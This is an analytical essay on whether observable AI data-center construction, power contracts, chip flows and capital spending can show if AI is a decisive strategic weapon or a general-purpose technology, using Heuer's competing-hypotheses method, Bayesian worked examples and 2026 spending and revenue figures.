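# Can data centers, power contracts and chip flows show whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology?

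## What would a warning from compute have to tell us?

Companies train and run modern AI systems on specialized chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. They install these chips by the hundred thousand in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Because chips, buildings and power lines are physical, outsiders can look for them. Governments follow chip exports, analysts read building permits and utility filings, and anyone with the money can buy satellite images of a construction site.

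People track the construction of AI data centers, their power supply and the chips inside them partly for commercial reasons. They also do it for strategic warning, by which intelligence services mean noticing a rival's dangerous preparations while there is still time to respond. If advanced AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, this buildout might be the earliest outward sign that somebody was close to getting it. But companies might build much the same things if AI turned out to be a widely available technology with no single winner. Whether the buildout can serve as a warning depends on how it would differ between the two cases.

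### The two regimes

In the weapon-like regime, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive and lasting strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a prominent statement of this idea, written by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lead to a "superweapon" with one of two levels of effect. They call the lower level subnuclear dominance, in which a state could, for instance, wreck a rival's critical infrastructure in one sudden cyberattack while the rival's nuclear deterrent stayed intact. The higher level is a "strategic monopoly" on power, which a state might gain by finding submarines that now hide in the ocean, locating every mobile launcher on land, or building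 a missile defense that leaves the other side unable to strike back.

The claim that the first to arrive would stay ahead rests largely on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the end state a "decisive strategic advantage" and cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive.

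Some people who take advanced AI seriously doubt that it could give a state the higher grade of advantage, a strategic monopoly. In the essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy a whole arsenal on the first attempt, without a real-world test, while the defender could deploy decoys, randomize and keep systems off the network. This objection is strong against a strategic monopoly but much weaker against subnuclear dominance, which by definition leaves the nuclear deterrent intact.

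In the general-purpose regime, AI spreads like electricity. Many suppliers offer it, and the economies and armed forces that use it best gain the advantage. In an early statement of this view, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, placed AI closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a nuclear device. Electricity changed warfare through radio, radar and electrical detonators, which replaced burning fuses. Countries rarely keep the underlying technology to themselves. Stealth, a discrete technology with only military purposes, was one of the few exceptions that CNAS could name. The aircraft carrier was more typical. Britain invented it and saw it as a spotter for its battleships, but the United States and Japan realized that it was a floating airfield.

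In *AI and International Security*, written for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose advances and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons have. For example, clockmakers developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had previously been safe from them. More recently, the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge grouped AI with electricity and telecommunications, and asked why the arms-race metaphor persists.

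Hendrycks and colleagues do not deny that AI has many uses, but they object that comparing it to electricity leaves out the danger. They prefer a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which also has civilian uses. The remaining dispute is whether one of AI's many uses would end the competition if one side reached it first.

### What a mistake would cost

Proposals differ for a government that believes in the weapon-like regime. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) concludes that if profound disruption is imminent, the United States should go all-out to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues think openly rushing to acquire AGI would invite attack. They want states to monitor one another's projects and deter any bid for monopoly by threatening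 sabotage, to guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium, and to manufacture more chips at home.

If AI is a general-purpose technology, the recommended policies are slower and less dramatic. CNAS's 2018 list includes technical education, immigration rules that attract researchers, faster government purchasing of AI tools, and a standing program to measure how AI capabilities advance and spread abroad. The Bennett School advises countries to secure a place in global production networks and fix weak points in their AI infrastructure.

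Following the wrong advice is harmful either way. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new CNAS report in which Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, considers options for a state that falls behind in the race to AGI, from infiltration and cyberattack to military strikes on data centers. If those data centers were only serving chatbots and office software, the attacker would have risked war with a nuclear power over a threat that didn't exist. A mistaken belief is enough to cause this. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whatever its real state. A milder false alarm wastes money and diplomatic effort. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* accuses Washington of such waste and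 likens its approach to AGI to the race for the atomic bomb.

The opposite error is to spend a decade on visas and procurement while a rival approaches a monopoly. If the weapon-like view is right, there may be no later chance to correct this error. In a simple two-country scenario from Pruet and colleagues, one country leads in AI and the other, permanently behind, must either try to cripple the leader's AI capability or wait. The laggard's best choice depends on how AI develops, though the leader's data centers could look the same either way. The laggard loses by attacking and can live with waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it has a much stronger reason to strike if AI quickly brings a decisive advantage.

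Observers also cannot infer the regime from the policies that governments and their advisers favor. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call AI a general-purpose enabling capability and reject its treatment as a class of weapons. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote that passage. Yet they recommend denying the capability to China as broadly as possible, as someone who believed in the weapon-like regime might. According to Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica*, an Italian commentary of October 2026, Donald Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which fits the weapon-like regime, but also said that superintelligence could matter more than the Industrial Revolution, which fits the general-purpose one.

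### A range, with movement along it

Pruet and colleagues treat the two regimes as limiting cases, one in which AI capabilities improve gently as resources grow and one in which they jump. They place what they call "spiky" AI between the two, with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. Something like this has already entered the policy debate. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI systems have uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities and that companies no longer give the public access to their best models. He calls new releases national security events. But companies develop such models for a wide range of ordinary work.

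A technology can also move along the range between general-purpose technology and decisive weapon. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 there would be instruments that no planner expected within the service life of the missile submarines now on order. Nobody in this scenario set out to build an AI weapon, but if one country obtained the instruments first, a general-purpose research tool would have given it a weapon-like advantage. Evidence that AI resembles electricity this year therefore does not rule out a decisive capability ten years from now.

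We can draw each of the two limiting cases as a curve, with computing resources on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical. An observer can count chips to estimate how far a country has moved along the horizontal axis. But the two cases differ mainly in the shape of the curve, and the observer needs other evidence to determine that.

### Three tests for an indicator

To serve as a warning of the weapon-like regime, an observation has to pass three tests.

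A warning must come early enough to act on. For a data center, this depends on lead time, the interval between the first observable sign of the facility and its operation. The lead time needed varies with the response, because a diplomatic protest takes days and a new defense program takes years. In discussing whether AI will erode state secrets, Pruet and colleagues note that studying models after their development gives little useful warning. Watching construction gives earlier warning, since the building site exists before anyone trains a model in it.

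Others must be able to verify the warning. Secret intelligence may persuade one cabinet, but allies, legislatures and the rival will want evidence they can check. Anyone can re-examine a satellite photograph or a filed permit, but not a rumor from inside a laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to go further and accept inspections, partly to spare data centers that only run consumer services from attack.

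A warning must also be diagnostic, meaning much more probable in one regime than in the other, so that seeing it changes the odds between them. An indicator can be early and verifiable without being diagnostic. Suppose photographs reveal a huge new campus two years before it opens, and several independent groups confirm the finding. If a state bent on dominance and a cloud company with paying customers would both build such a campus, the discovery should hardly change anyone's view of which regime holds. CNAS anticipated this problem when it contrasted AI with the space race, saying that companies would probably build the key technologies anyway for commercial reasons.

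Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and argue against, a project in which the US government uses emergency powers to channel AI chips into a desert compound, fills it with top researchers, and declares that it wants superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly. Satellites would pick up this site as easily as the commercial campus. An observer would learn far more from it, because a company selling chatbots would not operate that way. But the project would only be evidence of what the US government believed about the technology, and the government could be wrong.

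*The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that size is a reliable indicator. It disputes equating military risk with training compute, arguing that a small specialized model that improves the hit rate of a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) can have more strategic impact than a far more powerful general-purpose model in benign use.

Compute is still informative in general. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that put the correlation between a model's compute and its performance on standard benchmarks above 95 percent, a pattern they say has held over fifteen orders of magnitude. If that is roughly right, knowing who has compute is good evidence about who could build the most capable AI, and how soon. A government would want to know this whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. It is harder to say whether compute can also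 help the government decide which of the two AI is, and the answer may differ between total compute and a particular feature of a site or shipment.

### From chip to power supply

The physical chain begins with the chip, either a graphics processor like those Nvidia sells or a custom design such as Google's TPU. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server. Operators install racks of networked servers in a data center, then connect the building to the grid or to its own generators. Chip flows (production, sale, import, re-export and smuggling) leave traces in company accounts and customs records, construction is visible from above, and electricity demand appears in permits and contracts.

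Chips vary in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. Electricity is usually measured as IT power, the capacity available to the computers, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). IT power excludes cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent according to Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of large sites from satellite images and permits. Its late-2026 list covers 96 data centers with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW with overheads. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

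The table compares the two units for the four largest sites by IT power on the Epoch AI list. The last column divides one by the other.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
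| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | about 1,210 |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in compute, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. An analyst who estimated New Carlisle's compute from its megawatts alone, using Memphis's ratio of compute to power, would overestimate it by about half.

The same chips can train AI models and run them. In training, a large number of chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model, for users or for the developer's own purposes, is called inference. In 2018 CNAS reasoned that if inference took orders of magnitude less hardware than training, AI could spread easily once a model had been trained. But in autumn 2024, as Pruet and colleagues recount, OpenAI announced models that use more computing to reason before they answer, and results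 on many difficult problems jumped at once. With enough reasoning, a model can do some tasks that it would otherwise fail. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest tracking a country's "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which it can produce AI output of a given quality.

We would expect heavy inference in a country whose firms and offices use AI all day, but the 10,000 artificial researchers of an intelligence recursion would need it too. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its specialized hardware and notes that the owner may use it to experiment on models, train them or deploy them.

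## Why would the same buildout be expected in either regime?

If a cloud company and a state seeking dominance would both build the same campus, finding that campus hardly changes the odds that AI is a decisive weapon rather than a general-purpose technology. The central argument against using compute as a warning applies this reasoning to the whole buildout and rests on four premises about why people build.

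### Four reasons to build

The general-purpose regime needs a great deal of hardware because so many people would use AI. If offices, hospitals and armies run models all day, the compute needed for inference grows with the number of users, even if no single model is remarkable. Suppliers would also compete on quality, and because more compute has generally gone with better benchmark results, they would train large models as well as run them. The premise that broad use needs a great deal of hardware could fail if engineers make models much more efficient, although cheaper AI could also attract enough extra use to keep demand for data centers high.

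In the weapon-like regime, the runner-up gets little or nothing, so firms and states have reason to build as fast as they can. Compute would help them train the decisive system and run the thousands of automated researchers that might design it. This reasoning holds only if hardware is the main constraint. If the decisive step were an idea that runs on modest equipment, the winner wouldn't need a record-size data center.

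Hardly anyone making these decisions knows which regime is real, and data centers take too long to build for companies to wait and find out. In an invented example, an idle data center costs a firm one unit of money, and lacking compute when a decisive system is within reach costs it 20. If the firm gives the weapon-like regime a probability of p, not building costs it 20p on average, and building costs it at most 1 − p. It should therefore build whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Two boards that put the probability at 6 percent and 90 percent would both approve the same data center.

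Companies and governments also build because their rivals do. A cloud company short of capacity loses customers to one that has it. A government that sees a rival building data centers can't rule out the worst explanation, and may order its own. Construction can then keep growing even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology, and it might have started with one company's mistake.

If these premises are right, a massive buildout is very likely in either regime, so seeing one should hardly change an observer's estimate of which regime we live in.

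### Evidence that fits every hypothesis

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. In its odds form:

*odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The odds here are the probability of the weapon-like regime divided by the probability of the general-purpose one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation in the weapon-like regime divided by its probability in the general-purpose regime. With W and G for the two regimes and E for the evidence:

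P(W|E) / P(G|E) = [P(W) / P(G)] × [P(E|W) / P(E|G)]

If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it is. The formula is simplified to allow only two possibilities, but AI could also fall between the regimes or disappoint.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a retired CIA officer, warned that evidence consistent with every hypothesis being considered may have no diagnostic value. His example was a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

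Heuer came to the problem through Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer whose defection divided the CIA for a decade. According to the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, Heuer was persuaded by a thousand-page case that Nosenko was a Soviet plant, then changed his mind after reading the case in Nosenko's defense. He decided that both authors had argued like lawyers, picking out the evidence that suited them. Writers can treat the buildout the same way. One can list every new campus as a step in a race for superintelligence, and another can list the same campuses as proof of healthy commercial demand. A reader may find either account convincing until they notice that both use the same evidence.

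Heuer's remedy, an eight-step method called analysis of competing hypotheses, centers on a table. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then goes row by row, judging how well each item fits each hypothesis and removing items that fit all of them. The analyst then works down the columns and tentatively prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

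To illustrate this, Heuer invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein had no value as evidence, since he might not do what he said. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were useful, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning to retaliate. If the four premises hold, the AI buildout is like Saddam's statement, because we would expect to see it whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology.

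Heuer was right to write "may", though, because an observation can be consistent with two hypotheses and still be much more probable under one of them. Suppose a type of campus has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the weapon-like regime and an 18 percent chance in the general-purpose one. It is consistent with both, but the likelihood ratio is 5. Heuer allowed for this by suggesting that analysts could replace the pluses and minuses in the table with probabilities. Critics of compute indicators therefore have to claim that the data centers are about equally likely in both regimes, not just that an ordinary company would build them too.

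### What happened when people used Heuer's method

Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, describes Heuer's work as still widely influential. There is less evidence that his method improves judgment. In the CIA obituary, James Bruce, a former colleague, credits the method with an early success. An analyst who had just taken a course Heuer helped teach used it to expose a Libyan deception, which had convinced American intelligence that an accidental fire had destroyed Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is one anecdote from a supporter, and the analyst might have spotted the deception without the method.

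Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organization either to half a day's training in the method or to a control group that could work however it liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. The analysts had all the relevant probabilities on paper, so Bayes' rule gave a correct answer if one treats the twelve facts as independent. The man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

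Training led more analysts to consider diagnostic value (80 percent, compared with 32 percent of the control group). But only 12 percent of the trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52 percent of the control group. Thirty-six percent of the trained group and 33 percent of the control group chose the right tribe, a difference that chance could easily explain. About a third of the trained analysts also reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

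The neglect of tribe sizes is the most worrying of these results for the question of AI regimes. The sizes are base rates, the probabilities one should start from before looking at the evidence, and Heuer's method includes no guidance on using them. Two observers who start at 20 percent and 2 percent should not reach the same probability after seeing the same campus. The trial was small, and most of its analysts were fairly new to the job. Its puzzle was also much tidier than real intelligence work, although Dhami and colleagues see no reason why the method would help more with messier problems.

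Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online panel and asked them whether a series of suspects were gang members or street artists, given a background check and reports from two informants of varying reliability. They then tested whether people's probabilities were coherent, for instance whether they added up to 100 percent and agreed with the same person's earlier judgments of how reliable such evidence was. People who used Heuer's method did no better than those who used no method.

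They also treated some evidence as favoring one hypothesis when it supported both equally, which is the error the method should prevent. Karvetski and Mandel had expected people to lean toward whichever hypothesis the evidence named. If people do this, an analyst who reads that a new campus is "for superintelligence" could easily count the label as evidence for the weapon-like regime.

These results are evidence against using the table as a procedure, but they don't affect the point about diagnostic value, which follows from Bayes' rule. Dhami and colleagues list Bayesian reasoning among the alternatives intelligence agencies might consider, but warn that analysts may need help with the calculations.

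### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer gives the weapon-like regime a 20 percent chance before looking at any construction, so the odds are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The observer gives a massive buildout a probability of 0.95 in the weapon-like regime, because nearly everyone able to race would do so, and 0.85 in the general-purpose regime, because customers might be slow to pay.

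The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or 1.12. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by this ratio gives odds of 0.279, or a probability of 21.8 percent. Observing the whole buildout therefore raises the probability of the weapon-like regime by less than two percentage points. An observation with a ratio of 5 would have raised the odds to 1.25 and the probability to 55.6 percent, making that regime the more likely one.

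An observer who started at 80 percent would end at 81.7 percent after seeing the same buildout. The two observers could watch the same construction for years and still disagree without either making an error.

The result is sensitive to the 0.85 probability assigned to a massive buildout in the general-purpose regime. A person who doubts that ordinary customers would ever pay for so much hardware might put that probability at 0.50. The ratio would then be 1.9, and the estimate would rise from 20 to 32 percent. The argument therefore depends more on its premise about broad demand than on any assumption about races or weapons.

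### Ten campuses are not ten pieces of evidence

Suppose ten companies each open a campus. It would be a mistake for an analyst to try to make up for weak evidence by multiplying the odds by about 1.12 for each one. Doing so would give a combined ratio of about 3.04 and a probability of about 43 percent, more than double the original estimate.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent once we know the regime, so that seeing one campus wouldn't help us predict the next. But real campuses share causes. Their owners read the same research, buy from the same few chip designers, rely on the same forecasts when they borrow, and watch one another. After nine companies have built, the tenth is almost certain to build in either regime, so its ratio is close to 1. In the extreme case, a single shared cause determines all ten decisions, so the ten campuses count as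 one observation and the estimate should stay at 21.8 percent.

People find it hard to account for overlap between pieces of evidence. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier experiment in which users of Heuer's method tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent. The tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A table with one row per item can make this mistake easier, because ten campuses fill ten rows and look like ten independent clues.

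Double counting can also happen with a single site. A building permit, a satellite photograph and a record of chip deliveries may all concern one campus. Together they make its existence and size much more certain, but they don't make its existence better evidence about the regime. An analyst who multiplies the odds once for each record is treating confirmation that the campus exists as new evidence about the regime.

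Thirteen independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.12, would together raise the observer's estimate from 20 percent to just over 50 percent. But it would be hard to find thirteen large builders who made their decisions independently.

### Investment as evidence of belief

The example so far assumes that builders know which regime they are in, but companies invest based on what their managers and lenders believe about AI, and governments based on what their leaders believe. Their investments are therefore evidence about the technology only to the extent that those beliefs are accurate.

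Suppose the builders' beliefs match the true regime 60 percent of the time. Builders go ahead with probability 0.95 if they believe in the weapon-like regime and 0.85 if they believe in the general-purpose regime. If the weapon-like regime is real, the chance of a buildout is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.91. If the general-purpose regime is real, it is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.89. The ratio of these two chances falls to about 1.02, so seeing a buildout raises the observer's probability of the weapon-like regime from 20 percent to 20.4 percent.

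Better spying would only partly fix this. Suppose a stolen memo proves that a company's leaders expect a decisive advantage. If such beliefs are right 60 percent of the time, the memo has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, and raises the estimated probability of the decisive-weapon regime to about 27 percent. The general-purpose regime remains much more likely, even though the spy now knows what the leaders believe.

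Some builders, however, may know far more than outsiders. A leading laboratory sees the results of its unreleased models and can measure how much of its own research they do. If such a laboratory's beliefs were right 90 percent of the time, proof that it believed AI was a decisive weapon would be a serious warning, with a ratio of 9 that would raise the observer's estimate from 20 percent to 69. But the laboratory's construction would still have a ratio of only 1.09, because it would probably build under either belief. Investment can serve as a warning only if builders are well informed and build differently depending on what they believe.

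Executives' public statements probably can't settle the question either. Whichever kind of technology AI is, a chief executive raising money has reasons to promise a world-changing system, and one facing regulators has reasons to describe an ordinary product. Heuer treated Saddam's public statement that he would not retaliate as consistent with every hypothesis, and therefore no help in choosing among them. That seems about right for both executives' statements.

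### Where the argument could fail

The four premises make it plausible that companies would build on a large scale in either regime, but "a massive buildout" is a coarse description. The premises don't show that companies would build the same amount, at the same time, or with the same mix of facilities. The board that gives the weapon-like regime a 6 percent chance and the board that gives it 90 percent may both approve a first campus, but they probably wouldn't both approve a fifth.

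The table splits the buildout from the worked example into an ordinary and an outsized one. Their probabilities still add up to 0.95 in the weapon-like regime and 0.85 in the general-purpose regime. The split is invented, like the other numbers, and the last column again starts from 20 percent.

| Observation | Probability if weapon-like | Probability if general-purpose | Likelihood ratio | Revised chance of weapon-like regime |
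|---|---|---|---|---|
| No massive buildout | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 7.7% |
| Ordinary massive buildout | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 16.4% |
| Outsized buildout | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 40.0% |

An observer who records only that a buildout happened gets a likelihood ratio of 1.12 and learns almost nothing. If the observer also records its size, the probability of the weapon-like regime could rise from 20 percent to 40, or an ordinary buildout could turn out to be mild evidence against that regime. This is the best reply to the argument from Bayes' rule, because it keeps the formula and changes only the observation.

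This reply works only if observers decide what counts as outsized before they see the figures. Otherwise, they can fit the label to whatever gets built. Heuer similarly advised analysts to specify in advance what would change their minds. The reply also depends on how accurate the builders' beliefs are. If builders are right only 60 percent of the time, the ratio for an outsized buildout drops from 2.67 to 1.2, and the estimate reaches only 23 percent.

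Timing might also separate the regimes. If AI is a general-purpose technology, we would expect construction to keep roughly in step with paying customers, while those racing for a decisive weapon would spend far ahead of any revenue. But cloud companies also build before demand arrives, because construction is slow, so only a large and lasting gap between spending and revenue would help distinguish the regimes. The makeup of the buildout, such as who pays for a site and whether it serves any customers, might be more informative than its size or timing.

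The top row of the table shows that seeing no massive buildout would move the estimate by twelve points, while seeing one moved it by less than two. The absence of something everybody expected can teach an observer much more than its presence. Heuer illustrated this with the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that did not bark. Such clues are rare, and in this example the observer had only a 13 percent chance of seeing no buildout.

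A buildout that appears to be absent may also be hidden. Heuer discussed India's nuclear tests of 1998, before which American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. He objected that analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see preparations that India was trying to conceal. The same question applies to AI, because a state racing for a decisive weapon has a motive for secrecy that a cloud company lacks. In the worked example, if only about one in ten weapon-like buildouts were concealed, an apparent absence would be equally probable in both regimes and so would not be evidence for either.

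A buildout that started and then collapsed would be harder to interpret. Commercial builders stop when customers don't pay, whereas people convinced that a decisive system was close would try to carry on, perhaps with government money. A collapse would therefore favor the general-purpose regime, but it would also fit a third hypothesis, that AI had disappointed everyone and neither regime was near. This is why Heuer's first step was to list all the reasonable hypotheses. Construction that continued at full speed after its commercial justification had gone would be more revealing than a collapse. Ordinary demand could no longer explain it, so it would be good evidence that the builders, at least, believed they were in a race.

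## Does the size of the spending, or who pays for it, separate the regimes?

If companies spent more on AI than any plausible commercial return could justify, that would point toward the weapon-like regime, or at least toward builders who believe in it, because an ordinary cloud company would have stopped sooner. Applying this test means comparing what companies spend on AI with what they earn from it and what they would need to earn.

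### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. This capital expenditure was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for all of 2026 add up to $720–740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Not all of this is for AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter, for example, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

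Until recently, these companies could pay for construction from their operating cash flow. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, finds that Oracle and the other four companies had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations generated $542.9 billion in cash. This was the first time spending had exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. Epoch AI had projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, because spending had grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023 and operating cash flow by about 23 percent.

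The five companies are still profitable. They pay for a server at once but spread its cost over several years in their accounts, so a fast-growing company can run short of cash while reporting a profit. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) relays a forecast by the rating agency S&P that the five companies and SpaceX will spend more than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029.

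Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that US investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The estimate combines data-center construction, networking equipment and company spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, though Epoch AI cautions that some of the extra computers may be unrelated to AI. Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times* arrived at a lower figure of about 1 percent, roughly half the share of the 1990s dot-com boom and similar to that of the American shale boom in the mid-2010s. Investors in those booms wanted profits, so a share of GDP this large does not indicate a race for a weapon.

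An observer could instead compare spending with earlier forecasts. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street expected AI capital expenditure for 2026 to be about $485 billion when forecasting in January, and about $730 billion by July. Spending was unusually high relative to the January forecast, but this does not separate the regimes because customers also increased their spending.

### What customers pay for AI

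Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million.

Quarterly results in such filings are normally unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, a figure that scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year.

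OpenAI's figures are weaker evidence because the company is still private and the numbers come from leaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* puts annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's outlook for the fourth quarter, but Reuters could not verify this.

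Cloud companies also earn money from AI, but adding their revenue to that of Anthropic and OpenAI would count some of it twice. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and Google, so part of what a customer pays Anthropic appears again as cloud revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) puts revenue from Microsoft's AI business at an annual rate of $37 billion, and adding that figure could also count some revenue twice.

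Anthropic's purchase commitments are less out of proportion to its revenue than their total suggests. *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes a reference to investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Only $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year to September 2027, less than the annualized revenue of October 2026, and much of the rest runs until 2045.

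Anthropic is also paying extra to get compute quickly. Nolan reports that the company blames its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. We would expect a company to do this if it needed more compute than it had, though some of that need was probably for training rather than serving customers.

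### How much revenue would justify the spending?

The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. If the four largest companies make capital expenditures of $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and three-quarters of that is for AI, their AI spending would be about $550 billion and $750 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Google's parent, put about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The remaining 35 percent went into data centers with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

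The calculation applies Alphabet's split to all four companies and assumes that the buildings last 20 years. It also assumes that investors want a return of 10 percent a year and that half of all revenue goes to running costs, including electricity, staff and research.

Repaying a dollar spent on servers over six years at 10 percent then takes about 23 cents a year, and repaying a dollar spent on buildings over 20 years takes about 12 cents. For the 2026 spending:

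*(0.65 × $550 billion × 0.230) + (0.35 × $550 billion × 0.117) ≈ $105 billion a year*

Only half of revenue is available for these payments, so customers would have to pay about $209 billion a year, or about $495 billion with the 2027 spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of about $131 billion in autumn 2026. The last column of the table starts from that figure and allows two years to reach the required revenue.

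| Useful life of servers | Revenue needed for 2026 spending | Revenue needed for 2026 and 2027 spending | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $209 billion | $495 billion | 94% |
| Four years | $271 billion | $640 billion | 121% |
| Three years | $333 billion | $786 billion | 145% |

These results are in the same range as an estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, reports that Cahn put the revenue needed at $600 billion a year, when the industry was earning roughly $50–100 billion. Dubach also warns that rapidly falling costs of running AI could make existing chips obsolete sooner than companies assume, which would move them down the table.

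Revenue would have to roughly double each year. Anthropic's revenue has been growing much faster than that. It grew 47 percent in the third quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple it if it continued for a year. But Nolan notes that this growth was down from 144 percent in the previous quarter, and OpenAI's reported annualized revenue was no higher in November than in September.

The starting figure leaves out other AI revenue, such as what Meta earns by using AI to improve its advertising, and the calculation leaves out earlier spending and other builders. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its figure for 2026. If all of that went into AI, customers would have to pay about $106 billion more a year.

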